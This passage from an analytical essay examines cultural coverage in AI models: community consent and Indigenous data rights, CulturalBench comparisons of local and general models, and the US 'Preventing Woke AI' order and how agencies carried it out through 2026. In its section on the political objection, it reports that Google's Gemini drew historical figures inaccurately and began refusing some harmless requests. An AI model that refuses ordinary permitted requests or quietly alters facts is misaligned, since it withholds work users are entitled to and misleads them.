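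AlKhamissi and colleagues propose involving communities in design from the start and recording disagreements as information instead of settling them by majority vote. They cite SEACrowd, a project with more than 400 contributors from Southeast Asia, as evidence that large collaborations are possible. However, people who volunteer may be no more typical of a community than those who post online.

The objection is strongest for image generators and for general questions such as "What do Kenyans eat?", where the system has to produce something typical. This can lead to stereotypes, as with the systems that added fondue to Swiss scenes and sombreros to Mexican ones. The objection is weaker for recognition, because correctly naming ugali in a photograph doesn't imply that all Kenyans eat it. A model trained on more dishes should also be less likely to fall back on one, provided that developers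 don't treat the list as complete.

### Consent and data ownership

Collecting pictures and descriptions of a culture can also be wrong even when they are accurate. Some Aboriginal Australian communities, for example, restrict who may see certain ceremonial objects. Adding photographs of these objects to a dataset would improve its coverage but violate the rules of the people it was meant to serve.

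The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. The principles give Indigenous peoples authority over data about them as groups, whereas ordinary consent and copyright mostly protect individuals. A tourist who photographs a ceremony may own the photograph, but the principles would still give the community a say in its use.

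Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered recordings of speakers of the Māori language to build speech recognition for it. The broadcaster kept control of the recordings and developed a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which uses of the data should benefit Māori. A community could apply the same approach to photographs of its instruments or clothing.

Commercial and academic benchmarks involve local people differently. For its safety benchmark, MLCommons lets regional partners write the questions, check them with others from the same culture and define what counts as a good answer. The partners include AI Verify in Singapore, the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, Seoul National University, Microsoft and Google. Such partners can judge whether an answer is accurate and appropriate, but this role does not give them the authority to release knowledge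 that belongs to a particular village or people.

If developers respect a community's decision not to share its knowledge, their models will score lower on its concepts and fall short of a goal of equal accuracy. A better goal would be to offer good coverage to every community that wants it. Refusal matters more with open models, because developers can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A community can more easily withdraw a page from a collection that a model searches.

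These restrictions don't apply to most of the concepts in the tests. For example, people play the nadaswaram at public weddings, and restaurants advertise their dishes. The dispute over such concepts is more about who profits from them than about secrecy.

### Local models instead of one general model

Someone who supports pluralistic representation may still doubt that one general model is the way to achieve it. A model built in a country with local data and staff might represent that country better and give its people more control.

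Chiu and colleagues compared seven models on the harder version of *CulturalBench* and found that models developed in a region did not outperform others on questions about that region. On questions about East Asia, GPT-4o (2024) scored 64.6%, ahead of the Chinese models DeepSeek V3 (2024) at 61.3% and Qwen2.5 72B (2024) at 58.8%. On Western Europe, GPT-4o scored 56.2% and the French model Mistral Large (2024) scored 44.6%. The test uses only English text.

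These results are weaker evidence about local models than they seem, because Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral are general models built for a worldwide market by companies based in China and France. GPT-4o may have come first because it was the strongest model overall. A local model would still have a home advantage if it trailed GPT-4o by less in its home region than elsewhere. GPT-4o's 3-point lead over DeepSeek could also be due to chance. The 45 places have about 38 questions each on average, so if five are in East Asia, each model's score there has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

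*CulturalBench* is evidence against assuming that a company's location ensures its models' cultural knowledge. A fairer test of local models would be to train the same base model with and without a large amount of local material, then compare both versions with a general model that can search local pages. Retrieval helped models only when the pages were relevant, so search would help the general model only if relevant local pages exist and are easy to find.

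The choice also depends on who the users are. A Tamil model might serve users in Chennai well but be less useful to a Tamil family in Malaysia that wants to identify both a nadaswaram and a Malay dish. Small communities may not be able to afford their own model. But a community that distrusts foreign companies may reasonably prefer a less accurate model that it controls.

### Waiting for the gap to close

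General progress might make special effort on culture-specific concepts unnecessary. On *CulturalBench*, newer GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models did better than older ones. The latest gains were small, which Chiu and colleagues take as a sign that some models were approaching a performance ceiling. This is a slowdown rather than a strict ceiling, since the best model, OpenAI's o1 (2024), scored about 61% and people scored 92.4%. Progress has since continued, as the results on Polish pictures show.

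However, overall progress does not necessarily close the gap between cultures. On CultureVerse, even the better models were more likely to be wrong about Africa than about the Americas.

The claim that the gap will close "without special effort" is also unclear, because developers have already dropped English-only filters, set separate thresholds for each language and added material in thinly covered areas. If the gap shrinks, these decisions will be part of the reason. Even if waiting eventually works, people will get worse answers in the meantime, and anyone arguing for patience has to account for that.

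### The political objection

Some opponents argue that engineering diversity into AI systems makes them less truthful. The best-known example is Google's Gemini, which users found in February 2024 drew people of various races when asked for historical figures such as America's Founding Fathers or German soldiers of the Second World War. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also begun refusing some harmless requests.

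President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, seems to refer to this episode without naming Google. It describes a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because its training put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. The order restricts federal agencies to language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

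The objection is valid for the Gemini pictures. The Founding Fathers were real people whose appearance is known from portraits, and the system showed them inaccurately. Users also couldn't see the choice Google had made for them. The same reasoning applies to the hidden rewriting step that adds sombreros to Mexican scenes.

It is less clear what the objection implies when a prompt leaves details open, as "a doctor" does with race and sex. A generator that follows its training data will reproduce whatever mix the web contains, while a developer who adjusts the mix has to choose whether to match the doctors of the user's country, those of the world or some other standard. None of these options is obviously neutral. Disclosing the choice would at least let users object to it or override it, and the order's exception for judgements that users can readily see suggests this solution.

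### Whether the objection reaches recognition

Naming a nadaswaram correctly makes the model more accurate without changing any fact to suit a preferred outcome, so the truth-seeking principle would seem to favour it. The order's examples concern race, sex and gender, and its text does not mention knowledge of foreign instruments or dishes.

An opponent could still object that a developer who gives up 2 points of accuracy on common objects to gain more on landmarks outside the West is sacrificing truth to an agenda. But both sides of that trade are measures of accuracy, and a developer who keeps only English captions has also decided which pictures matter. The objection is stronger when the correct answer is disputed, such as which of two countries a dish comes from. A model that reported the dispute would comply with the order and satisfy most supporters of pluralism.

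The order's main example is an image generator, but its definition covers models that produce natural-language responses. It could therefore include a vision-language model that answers in text, but not a pure image generator. For this reason, OMB, the White House budget office, tells agencies in its guidance on the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), to apply the guidance's documentation requirements to image and multimodal generators "where practicable". OMB also expects that agencies will sometimes need benchmarks that compare performance across languages. This does not require models to recognise the world's instruments, but it shows that testing for uneven performance is compatible with the policy.

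### The order's status in late 2026

The order applies to federal purchasing and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. Companies may still change the product they sell to everyone if maintaining a separate federal version is too much trouble.

OMB issued its guidance on December 11, 2025, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must at least supply a usage policy, documentation such as a model card, help for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026), in *Lawfare*, criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

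Agencies now differ in how they carry out the order. The Pentagon's guidance of October 20, 2026 states that compliance is mandatory and provides model contract language based on the principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has softened its terms. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of its draft, including the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

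The final GSA clause mostly drops that term, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. The government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026 as a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

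The order remains in force, but the terms vendors must accept depend on which agency is buying. As reported, none of these terms would penalise a company for teaching its model more about rare concepts.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes would end if people had better evidence. Others would continue even if everyone agreed on every measurement.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What bears on it |
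|---|---|---|
| Does covering rare concepts make a model worse at common ones? | Fact | Training runs at several sizes, with and without the added data |
| Will the gap close without special effort? | Fact | Regional scores for successive models on the same unpublished test |
| Do local models know their own culture better? | Fact | The same base model with and without local training |
| Do models narrow what people write, cook or draw? | Fact | Comparisons over time of people who do and don't use them |
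| How much may most users lose so that a small community gains? | Value | The weight given to the average and to the worst-off |
| Who may permit the use of a community's knowledge? | Value and law | Individual ownership against collective authority |
| What should a generator draw when the prompt leaves it open? | Value | Which population to reflect, and how much users should control |

Facts can make a value disagreement less important. In the drum example, a minimum standard gained the smallest community 9 points, while the average user lost less than 0.2. Few people would object to that tradeoff. If the average user lost 5 points instead, people who agreed on all the numbers could reasonably reach different conclusions.

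Evidence about model performance matters less when the objection concerns consent. An experiment might show that training on photographs of a restricted ceremony would greatly improve a model, but the people who hold the ceremony could accept that result and still refuse to allow the photographs to be used.
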